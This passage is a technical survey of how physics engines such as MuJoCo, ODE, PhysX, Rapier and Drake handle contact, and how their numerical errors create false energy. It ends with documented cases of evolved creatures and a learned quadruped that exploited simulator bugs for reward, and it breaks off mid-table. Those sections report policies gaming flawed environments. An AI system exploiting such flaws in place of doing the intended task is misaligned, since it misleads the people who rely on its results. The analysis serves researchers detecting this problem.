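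The force first reaches zero at a landing speed of about 4 m/s, equivalent to a fall from 0.8 m. At this speed, the body coasts upward inside the floor until gravity slows it and the force returns. It must land at roughly 5.5 m/s to clear the surface, and even at 6 m/s it leaves at only 0.25 m/s, so by this measure the default floor has very little bounce.

A leg changes the result because its motors change a₀. If the leg pulls up just hard enough to cancel the foot's weight, a₀ is zero. The contact then ends when the reference acceleration reaches zero, 40 ms after touch, and the foot leaves at 13.5% of its landing speed, no matter how slowly it landed. A critically damped penalty spring without gravity gives the same percentage. If the leg pulls up harder, so that a₀ is +10 m/s², the contact in a 1 m/s landing ends after about 26 ms.

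A dropped ball is therefore a poor guide to how a policy can exploit this floor. The ball doesn't bounce, but a policy can change the contact force and the moment of release through its motor commands alone, even when the foot's depth and speed are the same.

### The trap in the damping ratio

People usually lower the damping ratio to make a contact bouncier. In the positive format, this stiffens the spring and leaves the damping unchanged. The damping, b, depends on the time constant but not on the damping ratio, while the stiffness, k, grows with the inverse square of the damping ratio. With the time constant at 0.02, lowering the damping ratio from 1 to 0.3 makes the spring 11 times as stiff.

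The *MuJoCo Solver Guide* from robolaweb labels the time constant "Stiffness", and a tip in MuJoCo's manual describes the same parameter as controlling softness. Both descriptions are correct only while the damping ratio stays fixed.

The table compares three settings for a passive landing at 1 m/s, using exact solutions with the default solimp.

| solref | Damping felt (1/s) | Stiffness felt (1/s²) | Resting depth | Greatest depth | Exit speed |
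|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 1 | 100 | 2,500 | 0.37 mm | 7.4 mm | no bounce |
| 0.02, 0.3 | 100 | 27,800 | 0.04 mm | 4.0 mm | 0.42 m/s |
| −2500, −30 | 30 | 2,500 | 0.37 mm | 13.5 mm | 0.37 m/s |

The settings in the last row add bounce without adding stiffness. The positive format can do the same if the time constant rises as the damping ratio falls, here with a time constant of 0.067 and a damping ratio of 0.3.

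The mistake matters when someone is testing whether a policy depends on bounce. If the policy does better after the damping ratio falls from 1 to 0.3, the improvement could come from either the rebound or the firmer support.

### What the time-step safeguard leaves out

The time constant should be at least twice the time step h, and MuJoCo enforces this unless the user turns off a flag called refsafe. The damping on the body is 2/timeconst, so at the limit it equals 1/h, and one step of damping removes all of the body's downward speed. With a shorter time constant, the damper would throw the body back up. MuJoCo's single-step integrators treat some other forces implicitly, meaning they account for how those forces will change during the step, but they don't do this for contact forces.

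The time step can therefore change the stiffness of a contact. A user who requests a time constant of 4 ms with a 5 ms step gets 10 ms, which makes the spring less than a sixth as stiff as requested. If the user then shortens the step to 2 ms to check the accuracy, the floor also becomes stiffer, so any change in the policy's behavior could come from the smaller step's greater accuracy or from the stiffer floor.

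The safeguard also limits only the damping. A low damping ratio can still make the spring too stiff for the time step. At the shortest permitted time constant, the damper stops the body in one step and the spring adds an upward speed of

entry depth / (4 × h × dampratio²)

The deepest possible entry is the landing speed times h, so the exit speed can reach the landing speed divided by 4 × dampratio². This limit is a quarter of the landing speed at a damping ratio of 1, equal to it at 0.5, and 2.8 times it at 0.3. With a 2 ms step and a solref of 0.004 and 0.3, a foot that lands at 1 m/s can leave at 2.8 m/s, with nearly eight times the energy, even with refsafe on. This is the same numerical error as the penalty spring's. The default settings are far from the range where it occurs because their time constant is ten steps long. The direct format has no time constant for refsafe to lengthen,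 so its users have to check stability themselves.

### A surface with no memory

The derivation of MuJoCo's soft contacts assumes that each surface has a deformation with its own position, speed and inertia, but the engine doesn't store that deformation from one step to the next. MuJoCo's developers illustrate the effect with a finger that presses into a soft material, pulls back faster than the material recovers, and presses again. On the second press, the simulated finger meets a fully recovered surface instead of the dent a real finger would have left.

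With the default settings, a dent released from rest would still have about 74% of its depth after 20 ms and 20% after 60 ms. If a policy makes a robot tap its feet on the floor many times a second, a real material with that recovery time would support the robot less than MuJoCo's floor does.

Forgetting the deformation also has an effect at first touch, which one can work out from the documented equations. The imagined surface has an inertia of d/(1 − d) times the body's mass, or 19 times at d = 0.95. When a 1 kg foot lands at 1 m/s, the equations treat the surface as already moving down with it at 1 m/s. That motion would hold 9.5 J, which nothing supplied, while the foot itself brings only 0.5 J. The damper normally removes the excess, but a leg can recover part of it:

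1. The foot lands with only its own weight on it and stops at a depth of 7.4 mm. It has done about 0.57 J of work on the floor.
2. At that moment, the leg presses down with about 360 N, which is just enough to hold the foot still.
3. The leg slowly eases off, and the floor raises the foot to the surface. Under a slowly changing load the floor has its higher stiffness of 50,000 N/m, so it does up to 1.35 J of work on the foot.

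Over the whole contact, the floor supplies nearly 0.8 J more than it absorbs, so it isn't passive. A shorter time step wouldn't remove this extra energy, because the exact solution has it too.

The leg gains energy only if it eases off slowly. If it eases off at a steady rate over 0.3 s, damping reduces the surplus to about 0.4 J, and if it takes much less than 0.1 s, there is no surplus. The amounts are small, since 0.8 J would lift a 30 kg robot by less than 3 mm. These figures are calculated for an idealized leg and are not evidence that any trained policy has learned to exploit the effect. But landing lightly and then shifting weight onto the foot is an ordinary way to walk, so a policy might collect some of this energy without any unusual movement.

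### Inertia from the starting pose

To apply the chosen impedance, MuJoCo needs a measure of how strongly the body resists being pushed at the contact point, which depends on the pose. When the leg is straight, a push on the sole has to move much of the trunk, but a bent leg can fold, so the foot moves more easily.

By default, MuJoCo estimates this resistance once, when the model compiles with the robot in its initial pose, and doesn't update it as the robot moves. The estimate also averages over directions and treats the contributions of different bodies as independent. MuJoCo's developers say the errors are usually modest but can become significant when long chains of links are far from the initial pose. In severe cases, the contact becomes almost infinitely hard and the simulation diverges.

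If a policy straightens a leg so that the true resistance is ten times the estimate, the effective impedance at the foot drops from 0.95 to about 0.66. A passive body would then rest about 2 mm deep instead of 0.37 mm, and a body landing at 1 m/s would sink to 10 mm. If the true resistance is lower than the estimate, the contact is harder than intended. A policy can therefore partly control the floor's softness by changing the robot's pose, and training for reward could lead it to do so.

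MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) lists a remedy in version 3.9.0, released on May 27. A flag called diagexact, off by default, computes the exact value for each contact in the current pose. The developers say it adds a modest amount of computing time.

The flag doesn't remove the effect of several contacts sharing one body. Four evenly loaded, frictionless contacts under a block let it sink only about 0.11 mm, less than a third of the depth for one contact. A foot that lands flat therefore gets firmer support than one that lands on a single point. Since version 3.8.0, released in April 2026, the engine's general method for convex shapes has returned several contact points by default. The developers report that this improves stability, but it can also change how far bodies in an existing model sink at rest.

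### Force before touching

Each shape has a margin, which is zero by default. A positive margin inflates the shape for contact, and MuJoCo adds the margins of the two shapes. With a total margin of 10 mm, force starts when the visible surfaces are 10 mm apart. A passive body on one contact then comes to rest about 9.6 mm above the floor.

MuJoCo's developers say that contacts that act from a distance can help an optimiser early in a search, when a hand that hasn't reached an object would otherwise get no signal about which way to move. They advise reducing the effect later so that the final solution is physically realistic. A policy trained without that later stage might never learn to make proper contact.

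A positive margin can also appear by accident. Before version 3.9.0, a second setting, gap, delayed the force until the distance between surfaces fell to margin minus gap. Now the force begins at the margin itself. A model file with both values at 0.1 m used to produce no force until the surfaces touched, but in a current version the same file produces force from 10 cm away. Setting the new margin to the old margin minus the old gap fixes this. Models with a gap of zero, which MuJoCo's developers call the vast majority, need no change.

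In the 2026 releases, false force also came from outside the contact settings. Version 3.7.0 introduced a new way to integrate the rotation of free bodies, such as a loose object in a robot's hand. According to the notes for 3.8.1, released less than a month later, the method could add energy when bodies were in contact. Version 3.11.0 replaced it. A study that trained a policy to handle loose objects should therefore report which version it used.

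### The developers' case for soft contact

MuJoCo's developers argue that soft and hard contact are both approximations to reality, and that soft contact is often the better one because real materials deform. In MuJoCo, a contact can push while the surfaces are separating, which a hard model doesn't allow. The developers consider this correct because a compressed material keeps pushing as it springs back. They also expect a block resting on a soft surface to rise a little when something pushes it sideways, as it does in MuJoCo.

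Their second argument is that hard contact with friction is difficult to compute. It leads to an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. MuJoCo's developers complain that many popular engines get around this with poorly documented shortcuts, which make it hard to tell what equations those engines solve. They concede that hardness in the worst case doesn't make typical cases slow. MuJoCo instead solves a convex problem, which has a single best solution that an algorithm can approach reliably. For typical robot models, the developers report that ten passes of a simple solver give a result practically indistinguishable from the exact one.

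Soft contact also makes it possible to calculate forces from an observed motion, which is called inverse dynamics. If a person pushes against a perfectly rigid wall, nothing moves, so the motion doesn't show how hard they pushed. If the wall is soft, the force can be calculated from how far their hand sinks in. In MuJoCo each motion corresponds to exactly one set of forces, so the engine can check its solver's result at every step by comparing the forces from the forward simulation with those that inverse dynamics calculates from the resulting motion. A large difference means the solver stopped too early.

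These are good reasons to prefer MuJoCo's equations to a badly solved hard contact, but they don't show that a particular floor is realistic. A 1 m/s landing that sinks 7 mm would pass the self-check, because the solver has solved the stated problem correctly. That depth might be reasonable for a gym mat, but it is far too much for a hard foot on concrete.

MuJoCo's default contact settings can't represent the same material for every robot. A real floor's stiffness doesn't depend on the robot, so a heavier robot sinks further into it. In MuJoCo, the stiffness scales with the mass that lands, from 2,500 N/m for a 1 kg foot to 25,000 N/m for a 10 kg foot, so both sink equally far.

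A user can correct much of this by fitting stiffness, damping and impedance. These three parameters are enough to match a foot's resting depth, how far it sinks on landing and its rebound. The developers list this rich choice of parameters among the model's advantages. But a fit made with one foot in one pose won't automatically hold for a different mass or pose.

The time step limits how hard the fitted floor can be. With critical damping and the shortest time constant that refsafe allows, a body landing at 1 m/s sinks 1.5 mm at a 2 ms step and 3.7 mm at 5 ms, according to the exact solution. To keep the depth below 1 mm, the step must be at most about 1.4 ms, which requires at least 40% more steps than the default 2 ms for the same simulated time.

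## How do other engines push overlapping bodies apart?

MuJoCo turns an overlap into a target acceleration. Many other engines turn it into a target speed, and some move the bodies apart without changing their speed. Hsu and Peters (2014) distinguish explicit penalty methods, such as the penalty spring, from constraint-based methods, which solve for all the contact forces together. An engine often combines several methods, and each can add false speed in a different way.

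Most examples here use a 1 kg body at rest, 5 mm deep in a floor with a restitution of 0, and a time step of 2 ms. The floor stores no energy, so any speed the body gains is false.

### Adding speed to remove overlap

The Open Dynamics Engine, or ODE, is a free physics library that treats contacts as hard by default. Because it takes fixed steps, bodies still end up inside each other, and the engine then removes a fraction β of the overlap per step. To do this, it requires the bodies to separate at a minimum speed:

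correcting speed = β × depth / h

ODE's *Manual* calls β the error reduction parameter, or ERP, and gives a default of 0.2. At that value, the correcting speed for the 5 mm overlap and 2 ms step is 0.5 m/s.

Even at a fraction of 0.2, the contact doesn't slow the body as it approaches the surface. After one step the body is 4 mm deep and the contact requires only 0.4 m/s, but the body is already moving faster. A contact can't pull, so only gravity slows the body. It passes the surface on the sixth step at about 0.4 m/s and peaks 8 mm above the floor, 13 mm above where it started. The first step alone added 0.125 J of kinetic energy that had no physical source.

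A landing returns much less speed. A body that arrives at speed v sinks in by at most vh before the contact is detected, so the correcting speed is at most βv, whatever the length of the time step. With the default ERP, the false bounce can return up to a fifth of the landing speed and 4% of the energy. The body would have to land at 2.5 m/s or more to leave at 0.5 m/s.

Larger gains need a deeper overlap than one step of falling produces. Training code can create one by resetting a robot with its feet inside the floor. Strong motors can also force two bodies together faster than an approximate solver separates them, and a body can sink for several steps if the engine misses a contact.

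ODE users often ask why bodies bounce when their restitution is zero, and the manual points to this correction. It suggests smaller time steps, a higher ERP or a variable step that the user programs. A higher ERP removes the overlap sooner, which the manual says makes the problem less visible, but it also increases the exit speed. At an ERP of 0.8, the top of the recommended range, the same 5 mm overlap produces an exit speed of 2 m/s, and a landing body can rebound with up to 80% of its landing speed. A smaller step makes a landing body sink in less, but if a body starts 5 mm deep, halving the step doubles its exit speed.

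The manual strongly discourages variable time steps. A resting body sinks slightly into the floor, to a depth that depends on the time step, so changing the step moves the resting position. The body then jitters and may gain energy.

ODE has a setting that limits how fast it pushes overlapping bodies apart, but by default there is no limit. A second setting lets bodies overlap by a small distance before this correction starts. Its default is zero, and the manual suggests about 0.001 to stop contacts from repeatedly breaking and re-forming.

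### ODE's other parameter

ODE's manual dismisses contacts made of virtual springs as "difficult to do right and extremely error-prone". Even so, the engine can reproduce a spring and damper exactly as an implicit integrator would compute them. It does this with a second parameter, constraint force mixing or CFM, which lets a contact fall short of its required speed in proportion to the force on it. For a spring of stiffness k and damping c, the manual gives

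- ERP = hk / (hk + c)
- CFM = 1 / (hk + c)

Solving for the spring stiffness k and damping c gives k = ERP / (h × CFM) and c = (1 − ERP) / CFM. In single precision, the default CFM is 10⁻⁵, so at a 2 ms step the default contact has a stiffness of 10 million N/m and damping of 80,000 N·s/m. In double precision, the default CFM is 10⁻¹⁰ and both values are 100,000 times larger.

The formula for k includes the time step, so halving the step without changing ERP and CFM doubles the stiffness. A test of whether a policy depends on the time step would therefore also change the floor's stiffness, unless the user recalculated both parameters.

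The implicit method computes the spring force from the depth at the end of the step rather than the start, so the error removes energy from the landing instead of adding it. In the earlier hand calculation, an undamped floor with ωh = 1.2 returned a body at up to 1.25 times its landing speed. An exact undamped spring would return it at its full landing speed. With ODE's formulas, the same floor returns it at between 0.23 and 0.56 of that speed, depending on the entry depth. A policy can therefore still more than double its rebound speed by controlling how deep the foot is when the engine checks for contact.

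As the undamped spring gets stiffer, ERP stays at 1 and CFM approaches 0. The contact then behaves like the hard floor that clears an overlap in one step, and its effective restitution can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Correcting position separately

The false speed in the first example arises because the engine gives the body velocity to move it out of the floor, and the body carries that velocity into the next step. With split impulse, the solver instead computes a separate, temporary velocity to remove the overlap, uses it to update the position, and then discards it. The body's ordinary velocity therefore includes only the effects of forces and collisions.

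Bullet, an open-source engine for games and robotics, supports both methods. The source code of version 2.82 sets the fraction to 0.2 for velocity correction and 0.8 for split impulse, and turns split impulse on. With a fraction of 0.8, the body in the example moves from 5 mm deep to 1 mm deep in one step and still has zero velocity. The larger fraction is safer with split impulse because the correcting speed doesn't persist.

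Even with split impulse on, Bullet uses it only for overlaps deeper than a threshold, which is 4 cm in its published code. The header of version 3.24, in a copy on Rust Digger, lists this threshold among the solver settings. For shallower overlaps, the solver adds the correcting speed to the ordinary velocity, as ODE does. A robot's foot rarely sinks 4 cm into a floor, so most foot contacts would get the velocity correction.

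Discarding the speed doesn't remove every false gain. A correction that moves a 1 kg body up by 5 mm still adds 0.049 J of potential energy without any force doing the work. It can also move a body forward. If a controller could keep making a robot's feet overlap a sloping surface, and each correction moved the robot 1 mm forward in a 2 ms step, the robot would advance at 0.5 m/s with a reported speed of zero. A reward based on the change in position would count that movement, unlike one based on the reported velocity.

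PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, uses a form of split impulse for all its rigid-body contacts. As NVIDIA's *Simulation* explains, a step has two sets of solver iterations:

1. Position iterations look for velocities that stop the bodies from approaching and also reduce the overlap. PhysX moves the bodies at these velocities.
2. Velocity iterations solve the contacts again, normally without the term for overlap. PhysX carries these velocities into the next step and reports them to the user.

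NVIDIA's solver runs four position iterations and one velocity iteration by default. NVIDIA warns users not to expect a body's reported velocity to match its change in position, especially when the body is in contact.

Without velocity iterations, the correcting speed remains after the position iterations. NVIDIA recommends one velocity iteration by default, but says its newer solver, Temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS), often works well with none. TGS divides the step into as many substeps as there are position iterations, which should keep overlaps small. The exception is a scene that starts with significant geometric errors, such as a robot with its feet in the floor.

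### Push-out caps and bounce thresholds in PhysX

PhysX also lets users set a maximum depenetration velocity, which NVIDIA's header file defines as a limit on the velocity that the solver can introduce to correct overlaps. The cap matters because the correction is proportional to 1/h, where h is the time step. According to *PxSceneDesc*, the reference page for PhysX scene settings, corrections become stronger as the step gets shorter. The page also documents a separate limit on the correction coefficient, but this limit is effectively infinite by default.

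If an engine tries to clear an overlap in one step, a cap on the separation speed has an effect only when the overlap is deeper than the cap times the time step h. With a step of 1/120 s, a cap of 1 m/s affects overlaps deeper than 8.3 mm. A body that kept the full 1 m/s after separating would rise 51 mm.

Isaac Lab is NVIDIA's framework for training robot policies. Its guide *Writing an Asset Configuration* uses a cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, as its example. The configuration caps the speed at which the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart at 100 m/s, and sets four position iterations and no velocity iterations. With a timestep of 1/120 s, the cap would have no effect until bodies overlapped by 83 cm. This is harmless for a cartpole, because the task doesn't depend on contact with a floor. But a user who copied these settings to a walking robot would have almost no protection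 from the false speed the robot could gain if a reset placed it partly inside the floor.

Isaac Lab's source code leaves the cap on depenetration velocity unset by default, so a published configuration that omits it may not show which value the training used. The game engine Unity exposes the same PhysX setting. *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, a page in Unity's documentation, says that very large values can cause instability and very small ones can fail to separate the bodies. A low cap can also keep a body in the floor for longer, and the floor supports it during that time.

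If two bodies approach each other more slowly than the bounce threshold, PhysX ignores the restitution of their materials. This setting is easy to mistake for a cap, but it doesn't affect the speed that PhysX adds to remove overlap, so a foot can land too slowly to bounce and still get a push.

Published thresholds differ by a factor of ten:

| Source | Bounce threshold | Equivalent drop height |
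|---|---|---|
| Unity's default | 2 m/s | 20 cm |
| Isaac Lab's default in late 2025 | 0.5 m/s | 13 mm |
| Isaac Lab's current example for manipulation | 0.2 m/s | 2 mm |

The first value comes from Unity's *Physics bounceThreshold*, the second from Isaac Lab's source code and the third from Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration*. The drop heights are v²/2g. PhysX's own default is 0.2 times a speed scale that the user sets for the scene.

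A policy can learn to use the sudden change in bounce at the threshold speed. With a restitution of 0.5, a foot that lands slightly faster than the threshold keeps a quarter of its energy, while one that lands slightly slower keeps none. If the restitution is 0, the threshold makes no difference.

Isaac Lab's manipulation example uses TGS with 8 to 64 position iterations, 1 to 4 velocity iterations, a step of 1/120 s and an extra stabilization pass. The page with this example recommends that pass only for steps longer than 1/30 s and warns that it corrupts the force readings of contact sensors. A policy that observes those forces, or gets a reward for gentle contact, would therefore train on incorrect numbers even if the motion looked right.

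The page also warns that when PhysX runs on a graphics processor, memory buffers that are too small can cause a crash or silently drop contacts. If PhysX drops a foot's contact for a few steps, the foot may be much deeper in the ground when the contact returns than it would have been on entry, and PhysX has to push it out from there.

PhysX can also replace a hard contact with a spring and damper. A user turns this on by giving the material a negative restitution, and PhysX uses its magnitude as the stiffness. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* describes the spring as implicit, so the spring's numerical errors should resemble those of ODE's soft contacts. NVIDIA says the method works best when the number and positions of the contact points don't change much between steps. A foot that rolls from heel to toe doesn't meet that condition.

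An optional flag makes the stiffness independent of mass, with these conversions:

- stiffness = (2π / time constant)²
- damping = 2 × damping ratio × √stiffness

PhysX's "time constant" is the period of an undamped oscillation, whereas MuJoCo's is 1 divided by the product of the natural frequency and the damping ratio. Using MuJoCo's default time constant of 0.02 s and damping ratio of 1 in PhysX's formulas would give a stiffness of about 98,700 per second squared. A landing body in MuJoCo meets a stiffness of 2,500 per second squared, so the floor in PhysX would be 39 times as stiff.

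### Frequency and damping ratio

Values for ERP and CFM are hard to choose by intuition. Erin Catto, who wrote the two-dimensional engine Box2D, recalls in *Soft Constraints* (2011) that they looked like fudge factors to him until he found that the formulas linking them to a spring and damper had a proper mathematical basis. Box2D and the newer engine Rapier let users describe a contact by its natural frequency in hertz and its damping ratio, from which the engines calculate the rest.

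For a frequency f, let ω = 2πf. A body of mass m needs a stiffness of mω² and damping of 2ζmω. Putting these into ODE's formula makes the mass cancel:

ERP = hω / (hω + 2ζ)

The fraction of overlap to remove now depends on the time step, so a shorter step no longer produces a more violent push. The table gives the exit speed of the body that starts at rest 5 mm deep, without gravity. One column uses ODE's default ERP with a hard contact, and the other uses a 30 Hz contact with a damping ratio of 1.

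| Time step | ERP fixed at 0.2 | 30 Hz, damping ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/60 s | 0.06 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 1/240 s | 0.24 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 1/1000 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| approaching zero | no limit | 0.35 m/s |

The soft contact still gives the body speed, because the spring behaves as if it were compressed by 5 mm. More damping reduces that speed. With a damping ratio of 10 and a step of 1/240 s, the body leaves at 0.04 m/s, but it stays in the floor for about a tenth of a second.

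Rapier's *Integration parameters* points out that this description of softness doesn't depend on the masses of the colliding bodies. That is convenient for games, but it also means that a heavier robot gets a stiffer floor, as it does with MuJoCo's default format.

Rapier combines soft contacts with several other safeguards. For a world measured in metres, the defaults are:

- a cap of 3 m/s on the speed that pushes bodies apart
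- an allowed error of 5 mm in the positions of bodies in contact
- contacts that start 20 mm before the surfaces meet, so that the solver can stop a body at the surface
- a main step of 1/60 s, divided into four solver iterations that act as substeps
- one stabilization pass per solver iteration

The stabilization pass solves the contacts again without the push-out term, so the correction's energy doesn't stay in the simulation. PhysX's velocity iterations do the same job. Setting the number of stabilization passes to zero would remove that protection, and the cap alone wouldn't prevent a noticeable exploit, since a body that kept 3 m/s would rise 46 cm.

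In an older Rapier source file, *integration parameters*, the allowed error was 1 mm. The comments define this error as overlap that the engine won't try to correct. At the current value of 5 mm, the body in the example would get no push. According to Rapier's documentation, the defaults suit video games and animation, and more realistic simulations may need different values.

### Penalty springs and converted settings

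Warp is NVIDIA's framework for writing simulation code that runs on graphics processors. Its original simulation module included a solver with plain penalty springs. The solver computes each force from the depth and speed at the start of a step, which adds false energy as in the hand calculation. Its damper acts only while the bodies approach each other, so by the earlier formula a contact with a damping ratio of 1 has a restitution of 0.37 even before numerical error.

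Brax, a Google simulator for reinforcement learning, has a "spring" mode named mainly for its joints, where springs hold the robot's parts together. Its contacts use impulses plus a correction proportional to the overlap, so they have the same weakness as ODE's velocity correction. Stretched joints may also add false energy, because their springs exchange energy with the robot in finite steps.

Newton, an open-source engine that took over the role of Warp's simulation module, offers several solvers for the same robot model. Users describe a surface by stiffness and damping. When they choose the MuJoCo solver, Newton converts the two numbers into a time constant and a damping ratio for solref. If the impedance is close to 1, MuJoCo's formulas give

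- time constant = 2 / damping
- damping ratio = damping / (2 × √stiffness)

Newton converts a stiffness of 2,500 and damping of 100 to a MuJoCo time constant of 0.02 s and damping ratio of 1, which it also uses when either input is zero or negative. A penalty solver treats the 2,500 as newtons per metre, so a 10 kg foot at rest on a single contact sinks 39 mm. In MuJoCo, the stiffness scales with mass, and the same foot sinks about 0.4 mm with the default impedance. Switching solvers to check a policy may therefore also change the floor from very soft to firm.

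For joint limits, Newton instead passes the stiffness and damping to MuJoCo in the direct format, as negative numbers, so a value of zero doesn't trigger the same replacement.

The conversion can also change where contact begins. MuJoCo's collision detection supports only convex meshes, so Newton replaces a hollow mesh with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. If a cup is a single mesh, the hull covers its opening and blocks a finger from reaching inside. The hull can also support an object where the visible surface would not, even when the contact force is correct.

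Genesis World's own solver also follows the solref and solimp convention, but a separate option sets a minimum time constant for correcting constraint errors, 0.01 s by default. At that minimum and with critical damping, a body that lands at 1 m/s sinks about 3.7 mm, half as far as on MuJoCo's default floor. Reducing the time constant in a Genesis model from 0.01 s to 0.005 s would have no effect unless the user also lowered the minimum.

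MuJoCo's way of describing contact has spread beyond MuJoCo, and Newton also uses one of MuJoCo's default settings. Testing a policy in a second simulator gives less independent evidence when both simulators use the same contact law. For example, a policy that relies on the floor cancelling most of a load before the surface has compressed could exploit the same effect in Newton's MuJoCo solver.

### Pressure fields and hard contact

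The methods described so far reduce an overlap to one or a few contact points, each with a depth. Drake, a robotics toolkit, can instead calculate pressure over an area. In its hydroelastic contact model, a soft body has an imaginary pressure field that is zero at its surface and rises towards its interior. When two soft bodies overlap, Drake finds the surface inside the overlap where their pressures are equal. It adds up the pressure over that surface to get the force and torque.

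If a flat rubber sole rests on a rigid floor, and the pressure rises linearly through a layer of thickness H to a maximum of E, the stiffness is E × area / H. With E at 10 million pascals, a 10 mm layer and 100 cm² of contact, the stiffness is 10 million N/m, and a 30 kg robot standing on that foot sinks 0.03 mm. The stiffness depends on the material, the layer thickness and the contact area, but not on the robot's mass or the number of contact points.

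When the foot tilts, a pressure field also changes the contact force more smoothly than point contacts do. If a contact point at a corner leaves the floor, all of its force disappears, and the remaining points have to make up the difference in the next step. With a pressure field, the contact area shrinks gradually and the force moves towards the edge that is still down. A policy then has fewer sudden changes in support to exploit.

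Drake can combine this with Hunt–Crossley damping, which multiplies the elastic force by a factor that grows with the speed of approach. The damping force is zero at first touch because the elastic force is zero then, but in MuJoCo's default contact the damper produces its largest force at the start of a landing.

Finite time steps still cause errors with the pressure field. A body can enter the floor between two checks and meet pressure that it did no work to build up. Drake's discrete solvers limit this error by calculating the contact force together with the velocity at the end of the step. In an implicit scheme like this, the error usually appears as lost energy rather than extra speed.

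Newton's own collision detection also supports hydroelastic contacts, as Drake does, and can pass them to the MuJoCo solver if the user turns off MuJoCo's built-in detection.

Dojo, a research engine for robotics, tries to prevent overlap. Its solver applies the hard-contact rule described earlier. At the end of every step, neither the gap nor the normal force can be negative, and their product must be zero. Unlike ODE, which tests the gap before the motion, Dojo tests it afterwards, so a body that starts above the floor doesn't sink into it and needs no later correction.

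The solver can't bring the product of contact force and gap to zero in one calculation, so it first requires the product to equal a small positive number and then reduces that number. If the product is still above zero when the solver stops, the force acts across a gap. With a remaining product of 0.0001 N·m, for example, a floor pushes up with 10 N when the foot is still 0.01 mm above it. Users can stop the solver earlier to get smoother derivatives for an optimiser, but the foot then gets more support before it touches the floor.

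Dojo's contact conditions don't limit how fast a body that starts inside the floor is pushed out. The gap between the body and the floor must be zero or more at the end of the first step, so a body 5 mm deep has to move 5 mm in a 2 ms step. This requires a speed of 2.5 m/s, five times what ODE would give it by default, and the body would rise about 32 cm if it kept that speed on leaving the floor. Code that resets robots to random poses would therefore have to check that every foot starts above the ground.

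## How have evolved and learned walkers used the ground as a spring?

Researchers have traced some strange movements in simulation to the two faults described earlier. Evolved creatures gained energy that the simulator created by mistake. A quadruped with a learned controller bounced on a floor that created little or no energy but, unlike any ordinary floor, returned nearly all the energy it received.

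### Creatures that lengthened their own time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots, made of flexible cells, to move across the ground. Lehman and colleagues, including Cheney, describe what went wrong in their collection. To save computing time, the simulator set its time step according to body size. It treated creatures with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps, so creatures with few cells got long ones.

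Evolution then shrank the creatures to a few cells, and the time step became so long that their lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The engine pushed the cells back out, which gave the creatures energy they had not produced themselves. They vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

The penalty-spring formulas show why shrinking could help a walker gain energy from the ground. The limit on spurious energy grows with (ωh)², so doubling the time step quadruples it. A smaller body is also lighter, which raises ω. If the body moves as one piece and each ground cell carries a quarter of its former load, ω doubles, and the two changes together raise the limit 16-fold. A soft body would give different numbers, but longer time steps and lighter bodies would still make the problem worse.

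An upward push doesn't move a creature forward by itself, so friction probably turned the vibration into travel. Friction acts on a creature while the engine is pushing it up off the floor, but not once it is in the air. If its body is lopsided, it can move a little in the same direction with each hop.

Cheney's group made three changes:

- They increased the damping when a creature touched the ground.
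- They raised the minimum size of a creature.
- They adjusted the time-step calculation so that cells sank less far into the floor.

Only the last change addresses the cause. Extra damping removes energy, but with a long time step a strong damper can throw a body back, as the earlier calculations showed. A minimum size blocks the particular exploit that evolved. Lehman and colleagues report the three changes together, so we can't tell from their account how much each one contributed.

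Most policies can't change the simulator's accuracy this way. A walking policy can influence how deep its foot is when the engine checks for contact, but not the time between checks. Cheney's creatures could change that time, because the genes that set their size also set the time step. The adaptive time steps of Paulus and colleagues would be harder to exploit like this, because they depend on the estimated error. A creature that sank deep into the floor would get shorter time steps, whatever its size.

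### Jumpers that struck themselves

Karl Sims (1994) evolved creatures made of rigid blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. When he selected creatures for jumping, they exploited a bug in the code that detected and handled collisions. A creature that struck the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way shot into the air, according to a collection that Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, published 24 years after his experiments.

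The collision was between body parts, but the ground was probably involved too. Two parts of a body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which can't move the body's center of mass. So even if the collision created energy, the creature had to push against the floor to rise, unless the bug also made the two forces unequal.

Suppose a creature consists of two 1 kg blocks joined by a hinge, with the lower block resting on the floor. A faulty collision throws the upper block upward at 4 m/s, creating 8 J of energy. The floor stops the lower block from moving down. When the hinge pulls tight, the two blocks share the momentum and leave the floor at 2 m/s, rising about 20 cm. The hinge absorbs the remaining 4 J.

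The floor in this example passes the energy test for a passive surface. The lower block doesn't move while the floor pushes on it, so the floor does no work. Checking only the contacts between the creature and the ground would reveal nothing wrong, so the check also has to cover contacts between parts of the same body, such as a shin that hits a thigh.

Some of Sims's swimming creatures gained energy without any contact. His simulator updated motion with a simple Euler method, and its errors built up when parts moved fast. These creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and used the extra energy to swim at unrealistic speeds. Explicit Euler, the simplest version of the method, updates position using the old velocity. If a body part oscillates like an undamped spring with angular frequency ω, each time step of length h multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωh)². When ωh is 0.1, the energy grows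 1% per step and 2.7-fold in 100 steps. Semi-implicit Euler, which uses the new velocity, doesn't have this steady growth.

Rapid twitching alone doesn't prove a contact exploit. In the video game NERO, evolved robot characters learned to climb vertical walls by wiggling. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in the game's engine but don't say whether the bug affected contact forces.

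### A quadruped on a trampoline

The clearest learned case comes from a 2024 paper by Schwarke and colleagues, who trained a simulated quadruped on several contact models and compared the results. They used Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), which, unlike PPO, differentiates the simulated physics over a short stretch of time. SHAC uses a learned estimate for later rewards. On a penalty floor, it can directly calculate how a slightly deeper footfall would change the robot's motion.

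In SI units, the penalty floor's normal force was

normal force = 12,000 × depth + 3 × speed of approach

The damping term acted only while the foot was moving into the floor. A third parameter, set to 900, governed friction.

The reward had five terms:

| Term | What it rewarded | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk velocity | moving forward at 1 m/s | 1.0 |
| Trunk height | staying 0.45 m above the ground | 0.5 |
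| Trunk alignment | staying upright | 0.5 |
| Actions | small motor commands | 0.01 |
| Joint velocity | slow joints, through a penalty on squared speed | 0.001 |

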